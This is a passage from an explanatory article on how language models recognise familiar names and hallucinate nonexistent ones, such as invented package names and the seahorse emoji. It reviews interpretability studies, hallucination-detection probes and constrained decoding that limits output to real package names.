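Here d₁, d₂ and so on are fixed directions, each a is the strength of its direction, and b is a constant. "Sparse" means nearly all the a's are zero for any one token, so a direction is often active on only one recognisable kind of text.

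### Directions that signal a familiar name

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders to study Gemma 2, an open model from Google. They took basketball players, films, songs and cities from Wikidata, a public database, and tested whether the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of the model could complete facts about them. They labelled a name as known if a model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest.

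They then recorded which directions were active at the last token of each name. For a direction that might signal unknown names, they calculated a separation score:

score = (share of unknown names where it is active) − (share of known names where it is active)

A score of 1 would mean that the direction was active on every unknown name and no known one. For directions that signal known names, the subtraction is reversed. In the smaller Gemma model, the best scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 and then levelled off. To find directions that work for names in general, the researchers ranked each direction by its lowest score across the four types (players, films, songs and cities). The best of these directions also came from the middle layers and worked for all four types. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern.

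The direction for unknown names was also active on some near misses, including "Michael Joordan", the made-up film "20 Angry Men" and the made-up Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". The direction for known names was active on the real titles, "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine". The made-up titles consist entirely of common words, so the signal does not depend on odd spelling. But these near misses are examples, not a measured rate, and each slightly alters a very famous name.

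To find out whether the directions affect answers, Ferrando and colleagues added them to the residual stream while the model was running, a method known as steering:

new x = x + αd

With the unknown-name direction added, the chat version of the smaller Gemma model refused to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. It also refused a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-name direction instead reduced refusals slightly and made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to discuss.

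These additions were about twice as large as the states they changed, so they show only what the directions can do when pushed hard. The researchers got better evidence of how much the directions matter in normal use by altering the model's weights so that no component could write to the unknown-name direction. Refusals then fell sharply. Steering had weaker effects in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

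Part of the mechanism involves attention heads that copy facts from a name to the point where the model answers. These heads attend less to unknown names. Adding the unknown-name direction made them attend less even to known names, so less of the stored information reached the answer.

A model can have this signal and still give the wrong answer about its own knowledge. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew a given player, film, song or city, and required a yes or no. It leaned towards "yes" even for names it knew nothing about, and steering shifted its answers only a little.

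### A refusal that familiar names switch off

In 2025 Anthropic reported that its Claude models decline to answer by default, a result it called counter-intuitive. Its researchers had traced how features, which are similar to the directions above, strengthen or weaken one another inside Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Researchers asked a model which sport Michael Batkin plays, and the model did not recognise the name. Its "can't answer" features were active, and the tracing suggested that these switch on for almost any user question. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened them further, and the model apologised and said it had no record of such a person. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activated a group of "known answer" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model replied "basketball". When the researchers artificially strengthened the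 "known answer" features in the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess.

The refusal seems to come from post-training. Given the phrase "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside a conversation format, the same model continued with "Pickleball". People writing on the web rarely stop mid-sentence to admit ignorance, so a guess is the natural continuation.

The mechanism misfires when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave the title of a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Several "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they inhibited the refusal. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It declined without any intervention when asked about a less famous researcher.

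The same misfire could explain why models accept `serde_ultra`. A model trained on a lot of text about `serde` might recognise that part of the name, suppress its refusal and then write plausible code. This explanation extrapolates from people's names to package names, and the near misses in Gemma count somewhat against it, because "20 Angry Men" activated the unknown-name direction despite its familiar parts. Whether a model accepts a name may depend largely on whether it stores such names whole, as it probably does with a famous film title.

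The evidence from Claude also has gaps. Strengthening the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan, although the proposed mechanism suggests it should. The interventions that worked had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

### Flagging invented names as a model writes them

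Recognition directions concern names that are already in the prompt. To catch spontaneous inventions, a detector has to work on names that the model itself is writing. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes for this purpose. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state h at each token and calculates

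p = σ(w · h + b)

where w and b are learned numbers, and σ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. A name's score is the highest probability of any token in it. The probe adds almost no computing cost, because the model has to calculate h anyway.

The researchers had models write long, detailed answers, then used Claude Sonnet 4 with web search to mark which names, dates and citations had support. They measured the probes by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen invented item higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B. Semantic entropy, the comparison method, measures how much a model's repeated answers to the same question vary in meaning. The last two columns show results for a stronger probe that also adds a small number of trained parameters to the model.

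| Test | Semantic entropy, AUC | Linear probe, AUC | Stronger probe, AUC | Inventions caught with 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long general answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 72% |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 71% |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 95% |

When most names are real, most warnings from a probe with an AUC of 0.90 can still be wrong. Suppose a model writes 1,000 package names, of which 50 do not exist, which is close to the rates Churilov measured. With the accuracy in the first row, the probe would flag about 36 of the 50 but also 95 real packages, so only about 28% of its warnings would be correct. Obeso and colleagues consider the probes too unreliable for practical use. When they made Llama stop and abstain whenever the probe's score was too high, reducing false answers by a meaningful amount also removed about half of the correct ones.

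The training labels also mix obscure items with nonexistent ones, because the researchers counted an item as hallucinated if the web search found too little information about it. A human checker agreed with the labels on 84% of 50 items. In a separate check on passages with planted errors, the labelling procedure caught 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged items.

A probe trained on one model could also detect invented items in another model's text, typically with an AUC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. However, every probe did worse on text written by larger models. Obeso and colleagues suggest that larger models mention facts that the smaller ones never learned. If so, the probes flag some real items only because the model they were trained on does not recognise them.

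### Familiar or real?

The main objection to treating any of these signals as knowledge of a list is that a model may represent that it can recall facts about an item without representing that the item exists. Ferrando and colleagues found their directions using labels that separated names by whether the model could recall facts about them. Both groups of names came from a database of real things, so the search did not compare members with non-members.

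Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, found that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, even if it recalls it wrongly. Given the phrase "Barack Obama was born in the city of", a model might answer "Chicago" because Obama and Chicago are often mentioned together. The researchers gave models 12,293 such phrases and sorted the wrong answers by blocking the flow of information from the subject's name. If the block changed the model's output more than it did on average for correct answers, they attributed the error to an association with the name.

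LLaMA-3 8B made 1,406 errors driven by association and 7,381 that were not. Existing detectors separated the unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.93, but the AUC for the association-driven errors was only 0.48 to 0.69. Association-driven errors were also more common for popular subjects, making up 14% of answers about the most popular group and 1% of answers about the least popular. A low-risk signal is therefore less informative for famous names, where people are also most likely to trust the answer.

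The most direct way to test whether a model represents existence or only familiarity is to compare obscure real names with invented ones. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) makes this comparison in Bielik, a family of Polish language models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The study used the names of 42 famous athletes, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones. It also compared famous and invented names of cities, writers and musicians. A typical prompt asked the model to say in one sentence who a person was.

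Brzezinka measured how concentrated the activity of a feed-forward component was. If aᵢ is the activity of unit i, its share is

pᵢ = aᵢ² / (a₁² + a₂² + a₃² + …)

and the sum of the squared shares, p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …, measures concentration. It equals 1 if a single unit accounts for all the activity and 0.001 if 1,000 units contribute equally. The study also used a related entropy measure and reported the better of the two. Neither requires training on labelled examples, unlike the linear probe in the last column. The table gives the range of AUCs across four models for athletes.

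| Comparison | Concentration of activity | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Famous against invented | 0.95–0.98 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Famous against obscure but real | 0.97–1.00 | 1.00 |
| Obscure but real against invented | 0.70–0.82 | 0.82–0.91 |

The signal appears to separate famous athletes from obscure ones more easily than it separates obscure athletes from invented ones. A signal that tracked existence would do the opposite, since famous and obscure athletes are both real. Brzezinka concludes that the method "reads familiarity, not existence" and should not be used to tell obscure names from nonexistent ones.

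The last row is still above 0.5, so the models' states differed somewhat between obscure and invented names. Some of that difference is an artefact of choosing the best layer. When Brzezinka shuffled the labels in a comparison of the same size, the upper end of the chance results for the concentration measures was still about 0.70 to 0.72. The smallest model's 0.70 is therefore no evidence of a difference, while the best model's 0.82 probably is. That difference may arise because the invented names look slightly different from real ones, or because the models had read a few lines about some of the obscure athletes. The study used too few names to separate these explanations.

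Answers show the same confusion between invented and obscure real names. Under the same prompts, Gemma 4 12B, a newer Google model, refused in all five attempts for 24 of the 42 invented athletes and 28 of the 42 obscure real ones, but for only 7 of the famous ones. "I don't know this person" would be a fair reply for nearly all of the invented and obscure athletes, but "There is no such athlete" would be wrong for every obscure one.

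Jung and Gonen found a similar pattern on a larger scale when they compared invented terms and names with rare real ones, which occurred at most 15 times in their document collection. Across 64 combinations of model, question and item type, abstention rates on invented items correlated at 0.78 with those on rare items, but at only 0.31 with those on common items. The models also abstained in similar ways on rare and invented items, for example by expressing uncertainty or suggesting a different spelling. Jung and Gonen see this similarity as useful because invented items can stand in for rare ones in tests. It is a problem for closed inventories, though, because a model most needs to tell rare members from non-members.

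A language model can classify a familiar name as unreal. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) measures the average probability, over a range of prompts, that a model labels something as real. The researchers kept only items that the model put on the correct side of 50%, and had to drop just five, four of them made-up and one fictional. The final set contains 50 real things, such as the Rosetta Stone, 49 fictional ones and 47 newly made-up ones, such as the "Dornwick Plateau". Sherlock Holmes is more familiar than most real detectives, but a model has probably read many times that he is a character in stories, so it can remember his nonexistence like any other fact. It will have read such statements about hardly any plausible non-members of an inventory.

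*Epistemic Familiarity Is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) also separates existence from familiarity, by comparing statements about well-known fictional entities with statements about newly constructed ones. Neither group of statements has a truth value in the real world, so any difference between them must come from something other than existence, such as how much the model has read about the entities.

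A decisive test would use a single inventory and match real and unreal names by how often they occurred in the training text. Brzezinka matched famous and invented names by approximate length, which does not control for frequency. Comparing names that never occurred would not help, because a model could only use clues in their spelling. A more informative test would compare real packages mentioned five times with nonexistent packages also mentioned five times, for instance in forum posts that repeat a chatbot's mistake. If a model's internal states separated the two groups, the model would have learned something about existence from how people wrote about the names.

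### Does a model represent a list as complete?

A model's failure to recognize a name is good evidence that the name isn't real for emoji, but not for npm packages. To use familiarity properly, a model would therefore need some representation of how much of each list it has learned.

Differences between inventories are weak evidence that a model represents how complete its knowledge of each one is. In the *HalluLens* tests, GPT-4o accepted far fewer invented medicines than invented bacteria, possibly because it represents its knowledge of medicines as more complete. But developers also train models to be careful about medicines, which could produce the same difference without any such representation.

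Ferrando, Brzezinka, and Jung and Gonen all asked about one name at a time, which cannot show whether a model treats a list as complete. Asking for every member cannot show this either, because a model might recite them all from memory and still have no information that the list ends there. Removing one member from a full list and asking what is missing tests recall of that member, so a correct answer does not prove that the model treats the list as complete.

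A better test would hold familiarity constant and change the inventory. Researchers could choose invented names that produce equally strong unknown-name signals, then present some as emoji and others as npm packages. A model that represents its knowledge of emoji as complete should reject the invented emoji more firmly than the invented packages. The test would also need real emoji and packages, so that a model could not succeed by rejecting everything in one inventory. Researchers could then look for an internal signal that predicts this difference in rejection and steer it, as they have done with recognition directions.

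Numbered lists, such as the articles of the GDPR, are an exception because a model that has memorized the total can reject a higher number without relying on a familiarity signal.

### When recognition appears during training

Models seem to learn to detect names in general before they learn to distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compares a model's features at different points in pretraining. In Pythia-1B, the features at 1 and 4 billion tokens mainly detected word endings and word forms, such as irregular plurals. By 286 billion tokens, one feature detected names of several words. OLMo-1B's features developed in a similar order, though it may have kept more of its early ones. A general name detector does not distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, but features that do could develop from it.

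In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tracked recall as it developed. They trained small models, typically with eight layers and 44 million parameters, on biographies of invented people. Each person had a unique name and six facts, such as a birthplace and an employer. No fact gave any clue to another, so a model that predicted a fact correctly more often than chance had to have stored it. For comparison, the researchers calculated how well a model could do if it knew how common each answer was but nothing about any individual.

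The models improved quickly at first by learning general patterns, such as which birthplaces were common. They then stopped improving for a long time, and this plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people. After it, the models gradually learned facts about individuals.

During the plateau, the models increasingly attended to the person's name when they had to predict a fact, although their predictions did not yet improve. To test whether this mattered, Zucchet and colleagues trained new models with attention patterns copied from an older model. New models given patterns from after the plateau skipped it. Until attention connects the name with the fact, an error in predicting the fact does little to change what the model stores about the name.

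Before the models had learned facts about any individuals, they answered questions about unseen people by spreading probability over the common answers, which was the best they could do. As soon as they began to recall facts about people in the training text, they also became overconfident about people who were not in it.

The models were less confident about unseen people than about familiar ones, so they had some basis for telling the two apart. But nothing in their training rewarded them for labeling a name as unknown, because every training biography was about a member of the invented population.

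When a few people appeared much more often than the rest, the plateau was shorter, because the models saw those people often enough to develop the attention patterns for recall. But after the plateau, the models learned the rare people more slowly. Zucchet and colleagues got better results by training first on a small group of people and then on everyone. In a package registry, famous names may help a model learn how to recall packages at all, while the model learns obscure ones late or never.

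A model can recognise a name without reliably recalling facts about it. In Brzezinka's study, a probe on the smallest Bielik model separated famous athletes from invented ones with an AUC of 0.99, yet the model did not give five fully correct answers out of five for any of the 42 famous athletes. The largest model did so for 19. Some failures came from strict grading and answers that were cut short, but even under a more lenient standard the smallest model succeeded for only six.

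A signal for whether a statement is true may develop later still. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues trained tiny models on pairs of statements that were either both true or both random. In a typical run, the model memorised the true facts within about 1,000 training steps, but a simple probe started to separate true statements from false ones only after about 7,500. The signal helped the model predict the second statement, because a false first statement made the second likely to be false too. The researchers found a slight tendency for false claims to cluster in news articles, where claims that are certainly false occur together about twice as often as expected by chance.

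In this simple model, the truth signal comes from comparing a statement with a stored fact. It can flag "the capital of France is Rome" because the model has stored "Paris". It would probably not help with "`serde_ultra` is a Rust package", because the model has no stored fact that the statement contradicts.

Researchers can now test whether recognition of real names follows the same timetable. *LMEnt* (2025) provides models with up to 1 billion parameters, saved every 1,000 training steps, and an index of 400 million mentions of more than 7 million entities in their training text. With these, researchers could check how many mentions it takes for a recognition direction to respond to a name, and whether it responds before the model can recall any facts.

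### What later training changes

Zucchet and colleagues found that updating a model by training it further on new members of an inventory can damage what it already knows. When they trained their models on new people, recall of the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new ones. The damage was worse when there were more new people. Mixing in some of the old biographies helped the models recover but did not prevent the initial drop. The attention patterns stayed stable, so the models could still attend to the right parts of the text, but the new facts had apparently overwritten old ones in the feed-forward components. These were small models trained on a single type of text, and larger ones may be more robust.

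Further training in a specialist field can make a model more or less likely to accept invented names. MedGemma 4B, a medical version of Gemma 3, treated invented medical terms as real in 47% of Jung and Gonen's tests, compared with 90% for the general model. BioMistral, a biomedical version of Mistral 7B, did worse than the original (76% against 67%), and so did SaulLM, a legal version tested on legal terms (90% against 64%). Specialist training changes both what a model has read and how it answers, and these figures do not show which change was responsible.

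Training a model to refuse seems to use signals the model already has. Ferrando and colleagues used sparse autoencoders trained on the base version of Gemma 2, before any chat training, but the directions they found still controlled refusals in the chat version. The simplest explanation is that pretraining produced a signal for unfamiliar names, which helps with predicting text, and chat training then connected it to phrases such as "I don't have access to that information".

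If refusal training depends on existing signals, it should work only where those signals separate correct answers from errors. Cheang and colleagues tested this by training models to refuse questions they got wrong while still answering those they got right. The models learned to refuse 82% of the time for errors without a strong association with the subject, but only 33% of the time for errors driven by an association, whose internal states resemble those of correct answers.

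A strong internal signal has no effect on answers if post-training never connects it to refusal. The Bielik models gave 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes, of which two were refusals and one was hedged. The instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged the models from admitting ignorance, but Gemma 4 12B often refused under the same instruction. The difference is probably due to how the developers trained the models to respond, since the Bielik models' internal states separated famous athletes from the others almost perfectly.

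A model that uses recognition to decide when to refuse may wrongly reject members that join a list after its training ends. Ferrando and colleagues tested their directions on 283 songs released after the models' training cutoff. The unknown-name directions were active more often on these titles, and the known-name directions less often. This correctly reflected what the models had read, even though the songs exist. A model trained to treat an unfamiliar name as nonexistent would reject them along with "Turquoise Submarine", and a model whose training ended before September 2026 could reject the lighthouse emoji for the same reason.

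## Why do models insist that there is a seahorse emoji?

A recognition signal responds to unfamiliar names, so it helps little with the seahorse, a familiar animal that has no emoji. On 6 September 2025, a user of the social network X posted an exchange in which ChatGPT, then based on GPT-5, got this wrong. Other people asked other models whether the emoji exists, and within days someone had built a test around the question, SeahorseBench's *Seahorse Benchmark* (2025).

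In the test's published samples, Kimi K2 said there was a seahorse emoji and printed a unicorn. It then wrote that this was a unicorn, printed a horse, and rejected that too. It printed the same horse twice more before correctly concluding that no official seahorse emoji exists. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b repeatedly printed a dolphin in its reasoning, wrote several times that it was a dolphin, and was still printing dolphins when the sample ended. Qwen2.5 7B printed a long-necked dinosaur, described it as part of the "fish family", and ended its answer.

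In late 2025 Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, published a much longer response in which a model announced its final answer several times. The model gave the seahorse emoji's code as U+1F9AB, which is the code for the beaver emoji.

### The seahorse and the Unicode list

Unicode has never had a seahorse emoji, including in version 18.0, the latest as of December 2026. The Unicode Consortium declined a seahorse proposal in 2018, and nobody has seriously tried to get one added since, according to Emojipedia's *The Seahorse Emoji WAS Real (But Not the One You Remember)* (2026).

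The seahorse also cannot have been an emoji that was later removed. The Unicode Consortium's *Guidelines for Submitting Unicode® Emoji Proposals* (2026) rule out removing an emoji once it has a code, so this inventory has no former members comparable to repealed sections of a statute. The guidelines also reject proposals that rest mainly on a likeness to existing emoji. The Consortium may complete a small fixed set, such as the zodiac signs or the four card suits, but belonging to an open-ended series counts against a proposed item. Sea animals are such a series, so the existing octopus and crab emoji are not grounds for adding a seahorse.

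Sephton (2026), in *Long time no sea*, traced a seahorse picture to a Toshiba word processor from 1988, whose manual already called its built-in pictures "emoji". The seahorse took the dragon's place in the zodiac, because the Japanese word for seahorse means "the dragon's lost child". Few people can have used that machine, and Emojipedia hesitates to treat it as the origin of the widely shared memory of a seahorse emoji.

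### How "seahorse" plus "emoji" becomes a horse

Theia Vogel examined the failure in the 2025 post *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?*, which duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji* quotes. Vogel used a technique called the logit lens. A model normally applies its output layer only to the state from the last layer, which gives probabilities for the next token. The logit lens also applies the output layer to the states of the middle layers, which gives a provisional prediction at each layer. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) illustrates the technique.

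The output layer holds a row of numbers, u, for every token in the model's vocabulary. Given a state h, it calculates

score of token i = uᵢ · h

The dot means multiplying the two rows number by number and adding up the products. Tokens with higher scores get higher probabilities.

Vogel's lens showed the middle layers of an open model combining the idea of a seahorse with the idea of an emoji, which would be the right step if the emoji existed. Science Surf's *Is there a seahorse emoji?* (2025) reproduces an explanation, credited to Brian Huang, of how the model gets from that combination to a token. To print any token, the layers have to build a state that resembles the token's row in the output layer. A state for "fish" plus "emoji" resembles the row for the fish emoji, so the model prints a fish. There is no row for a seahorse emoji, so a nearby row gets the highest score.

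A made-up example shows the difference, using rows of three numbers that stand for "sea creature", "horse" and "emoji". The fish emoji has the row (1, 0, 1), the horse emoji (0, 1, 1) and the written word "seahorse" (1, 1, 0). The state is (1, 0, 2) just before the model prints a fish emoji and (1, 1, 2) just before it attempts a seahorse emoji.

| Available output | Score when the state means "fish emoji" | Score when the state means "seahorse emoji" |
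|---|---|---|
| Fish emoji | 3 | 3 |
| Horse emoji | 2 | 3 |
| The word "seahorse" | 1 | 2 |

A seahorse emoji with the row (1, 1, 1) would score 4 and win, but the vocabulary has no such row. The fish and the horse tie for the highest score instead, which is consistent with models printing a variety of animals. The winning score is 3 in both columns, so it can't be used to detect that the second output is wrong.

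Many models also build an emoji from several tokens. In UTF-8, the usual text encoding, the fish and horse face emojis share their first three bytes and differ only in the fourth. A model can therefore start an animal emoji before selecting the animal, and then it has to finish with one that exists.

This account fits the answers well, but the lens gives only a partial picture, as *interpreting GPT*, the post that introduced it, warns. The lens shows which tokens a state resembles, but not whether that resemblance causes the output. A researcher could test this by weakening the "horse" part of the middle state and seeing whether the model prints a fish instead. Outsiders cannot inspect the layers of GPT-5 or Claude, so the explanation is an extrapolation for those models.

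### Two errors and a loop

The model makes one error about the list of emoji and another about its own output. It treats "yes" as the likely answer when asked whether a seahorse emoji exists. Then, before it writes, it cannot detect that nothing in its vocabulary matches the internal state it has built. Spicker, in an essay on Vogel's analysis, treats the second error as a failure of self-knowledge, since a model can contain a lot of information about seahorses without containing information about which tokens it can print.

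The second error occurs because the output layer comes last, and its result cannot influence the calculations that produced it. The model can use that result only after the emoji is printed and becomes part of the input for the next token. The mistake is then easy to detect, because the model can recognize a horse emoji and compare it with the request.

Correcting the emoji doesn't change the model's false belief that a seahorse emoji exists. With a request, a failed attempt and an apology now in the text, the model is likely to try again, and it fails again because its output layer still has no seahorse. In Kimi K2's answer, the loop ended after four failures, perhaps because the accumulated failures made "there is no such emoji" the more probable continuation. Qwen2.5 7B avoided the loop only because it never detected its mistake.

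Know Your Meme's *Asking AI if There's a Seahorse Emoji* quotes an early theory from a commentator named van der Meulen, who pointed out that statements followed by corrections are very common in training text, which helps to explain why models write "wait, no" so readily. Van der Meulen also suggested that the model splits "seahorse" into "sea" and "horse" and so drifts towards other sea life. Splitting cannot be the whole cause, because "jellyfish" can split in the same way and a model can still print the jellyfish emoji. Futurism, a news site, linked ChatGPT's behaviour to sycophancy, the tendency to please users, but a user who simply asks whether an emoji exists gives little hint of which answer would please them.

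Invented package names cause no such loop. A model can spell `serde_ultra` from ordinary tokens, so the output matches what the model represented internally, and the mistake shows only when someone tries to install the package. A model can also write that a nonexistent emoji exists, but it cannot print the emoji, so the false belief becomes visible in the text.

### Did the belief come from people?

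The false belief is surprising in one respect, because Jung and Gonen found that models do better when asked directly whether something exists. In a post quoted on duncan.dev, Vogel suggests that models may have picked up the belief from the many people who hold it, or that models and people may have arrived at it separately because Unicode has so many other sea animals.

Many people mistakenly believe that there was a seahorse emoji. Sephton reports that they describe it in detail, as small, with a curled tail and usually facing left. In a petition titled *Reinstate the Seahorse Emoji to Our Keyboards*, people ask where it went. Emojipedia calls this a Mandela effect, a false memory that many people share, named after the mistaken belief that Nelson Mandela died in prison in the 1980s.

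Deepasri Prasad and Wilma Bainbridge (2022) studied such memories in *The Visual Mandela Effect as Evidence for Shared and Specific False Memories Across People*. They showed people well-known characters and logos alongside altered versions and asked which was the original. For seven of 40 images, people consistently favoured the same wrong version, such as a Pikachu with a black tip on its tail. Expectation did not explain every case, since many people remembered a horn-shaped basket behind the fruit in the Fruit of the Loom logo, although fruit more often comes on a plate. These findings make it credible that many people misremember an emoji in the same way, but the study concerned altered details of real images, not whole images that never existed.

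The web text that models learned from was mixed. In December 2024, Aziz and Cailey (2024) correctly complained in *Seahorse emoji request for iPhone* that seahorses had no emoji. Even the petition presents the emoji as gone. A model that copied such posts might say that the seahorse emoji used to exist, but the models said that it exists now. This is weak evidence that they were generalising rather than copying. The earlier illustration of the Tolerance Principle also suggested that the pattern of sea-animal emoji is strong enough to mislead a learner. Both processes may have contributed, with people generalising from the octopus and crab emoji and models then learning from what those people wrote.

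Other animals without an emoji, such as the walrus, the starfish and the stingray, could separate the two explanations. Researchers could ask people how likely each animal is to have an emoji, then keep those rated about as likely as the seahorse but whose supposed emoji hardly anyone had discussed online before the model's training ended. A model that generalised should accept these about as often as the seahorse, while one that learned from people's posts should accept the seahorse much more often. The test would also need real emoji, because a model that answered "yes" to everything would otherwise look as if it had generalised. A more direct experiment would follow Leong and Linzen's work on verbs by removing every passage about a seahorse emoji from the training text, training a new model and checking whether it still says the emoji exists.

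### What SeahorseBench measured

SeahorseBench is an informal test with a single question. It collected ten answers from each of six models, and another language model judged them against seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether an answer at first suggested that the emoji exists. The six models did not include GPT-5, whose answers first drew attention to the problem.

The program turns the judgements into a "delusion score", on which higher is worse. The six models averaged 154.33 in one release of SeahorseBench and 123.67 in another. If the numbers that label the releases are timestamps, the two are 85 minutes apart. In between, the wording of the judge's questions changed slightly and the models wrote new answers, and either change could have caused the drop of a fifth. In an earlier release, three models averaged zero. That may reflect a scoring fault, because one of the three was Kimi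 K2, whose later sample contains errors.

The judge also introduces errors. The program notes for lachlanglasgow's *Seahorse Benchmark* describe the judge's output as often noisy. As a last resort, the program assigns each "yes" and "no" to the questions in order, so one missing reply could shift all the later ones. One of the seven questions asks whether the model told the user to request the emoji from Unicode, which would be reasonable advice. The test also includes no real emoji, so a model that denied the existence of every emoji would score very well. The benchmark documents the failure in several models but does not support ranking them.

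### Answers in 2026

Newer models mostly answer correctly, though the evidence is equally informal. Opper's *Is there a seahorse emoji?* polled five models available in spring 2026, and all of them answered "no". In a second Opper poll, five of six did. The models chose from "yes", "no" and "maybe" and did not have to print the emoji, so the polls test for the false belief but not the loop.

One of the models, Sonar Pro, supported its vote with Emojipedia's statement that there is no official seahorse emoji. Many web pages have said the same since September 2025, and a model can now find them by searching or may have been trained on them. A model could learn from those pages that there is no seahorse emoji without getting any better at judging whether there is a walrus emoji.

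A test of another famous case suggests how to check. The programmer Simon Willison tries out new models by asking for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle, and people suspected that companies were training models for it. Willison (2026), in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, describes how Dylan Castillo had seven models draw every combination of eight animals and six vehicles, three times each. Willison reports that no model drew a pelican on a bicycle significantly better than its other pelicans and bicycles predicted. This is only weak evidence that models haven't been trained on the seahorse question, because drawing takes general skill, while a model can learn a missing fact from a single sentence. Researchers could still use the same design by asking a current model to print the emoji for a seahorse, for several animals whose missing emoji nobody discusses, and for several animals that do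 have one. If the model rejected the seahorse but printed a seal for the walrus, it would have learned that one emoji is missing without learning which others are.

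## What makes a model keep to the list?

A model can learn from a single web page that there is no seahorse emoji, but nobody will write such a page for every package name that does not exist. A separate program can store the complete, exact list and either check the names a model has written or prevent it from writing unlisted ones. Developers can also try to train more of the list into the model, which is less reliable but still helps when no such program is running.

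### Checking names after the model writes them

The simplest program takes each package name from an answer and looks it up in the registry. This works with any model, but the program must first identify the names correctly. An early version of the detector in *Names Can Hurt*, by Akash Raj and Sargam Sahu, mistook words such as "github" in ordinary sentences for packages. Raj and Sahu fixed this and added a table of packages whose import names differ from their registry names. On overlapping sets of requests, the share of requests for which the detector rejected all of a model's attempts fell from 79% to 29%, so many of the apparent inventions had been the detector's mistakes. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* similarly reports that modern coding models invented almost no packages on everyday tasks once the count allowed for differences between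 import and registry names.

A check also does not supply the right name. Raj and Sahu gave Llama 3.1 8B 300 Python requests, about a third of them designed to provoke invented package names. If the detector flagged a package, the model tried again with more random sampling, and if that also failed, Llama 3.3 70B answered instead. The first attempt passed on 186 requests, the second on 28 more, and the larger model passed on another 14. The other 72 answers still contained a flagged package. The two Llama models often invented the same names, so using a second model from a different developer might have produced more passing answers.

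### Letting the model complete only listed names

A program can also limit which tokens the model can choose while it is writing a name. The program stores the list as a prefix tree, in which names that begin alike share a path. If the list contains only `serde`, `serde_json`, `serde_yaml` and `tokio`, the program allows only tokens that can still lead to one of those four names at each point.

| Written so far | Allowed next |
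|---|---|
| Nothing | `serde` or `tok` |
| `serde` | An underscore, or the end of the name |
| `serde_` | `json` or `yaml` |
| `serde_json` or `serde_yaml` | The end of the name |
| `tok` | `io` |
| `tokio` | The end of the name |

The program sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the rest:

new probability = old probability / (total old probability of the allowed tokens)

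Suppose the model starts a name with `serde` 90% of the time and with `tok`, followed by `io`, 10% of the time. After `serde` it always writes an underscore. It then writes `ultra` 90% of the time, `json` 8% and `yaml` 2%. The program blocks `ultra`, so `json` rises to 80% and `yaml` to 20%. The table compares this with a program that lets the model write whole names freely, discards unlisted ones and tries again.

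| Name | No restriction | Restriction at each token | Discard and try again |
|---|---|---|---|
| `serde_ultra` | 81% | 0% | 0% |
| `serde_json` | 7.2% | 72% | 38% |
| `serde_yaml` | 1.8% | 18% | 9% |
| `tokio` | 10% | 10% | 53% |

The restricted model mostly writes `serde_json`, although `tokio` is the most probable name on the list. It usually begins with `serde` because the unlisted `serde_ultra` is so probable, and the program blocks that name only after the model has started it. *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (2025) treats this bias as one of two major problems with existing methods, the other being that prefix trees can be slow.

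Speed is now less of an obstacle. Xu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets*, build the tree letter by letter and work out in advance which tokens fit at each point. Preparing a list of 10,000 names for the model Qwen3-8B took 40 milliseconds. They cite much lower limits for commercial services, with a maximum of 1,000 options at OpenAI and failures at about 120 with Google's Gemini.

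*PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied restriction to Python packages. The program lets the model write freely until it starts to list packages after `pip install`, then allows only tokens that can lead to one of 706,618 names on PyPI. Building the structure that represents the list takes over four seconds, so the program builds it once and then loads it in less than a tenth of a second.

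The researchers tested five open models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters on 1,000 requests each. Without the program, 3.25% to 8.39% of the packages the models named did not exist. With it, all of them existed, but answers took 7% to 28% longer, an increase of at most about 0.6 seconds.

The result was zero because the program prevents the model from writing unlisted names after `pip install`. It does not cover names in import statements or in separate files that list a project's packages. Scores on HumanEval, a programming test, did not change, but that test asks for single functions, so the program would rarely have had to intervene. Existence rates also don't measure whether the models named the right packages. CodeLlama named 1,514 packages with the program and 1,004 without it, so some of the additional ones may have been unnecessary.

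### When the wanted item does not exist

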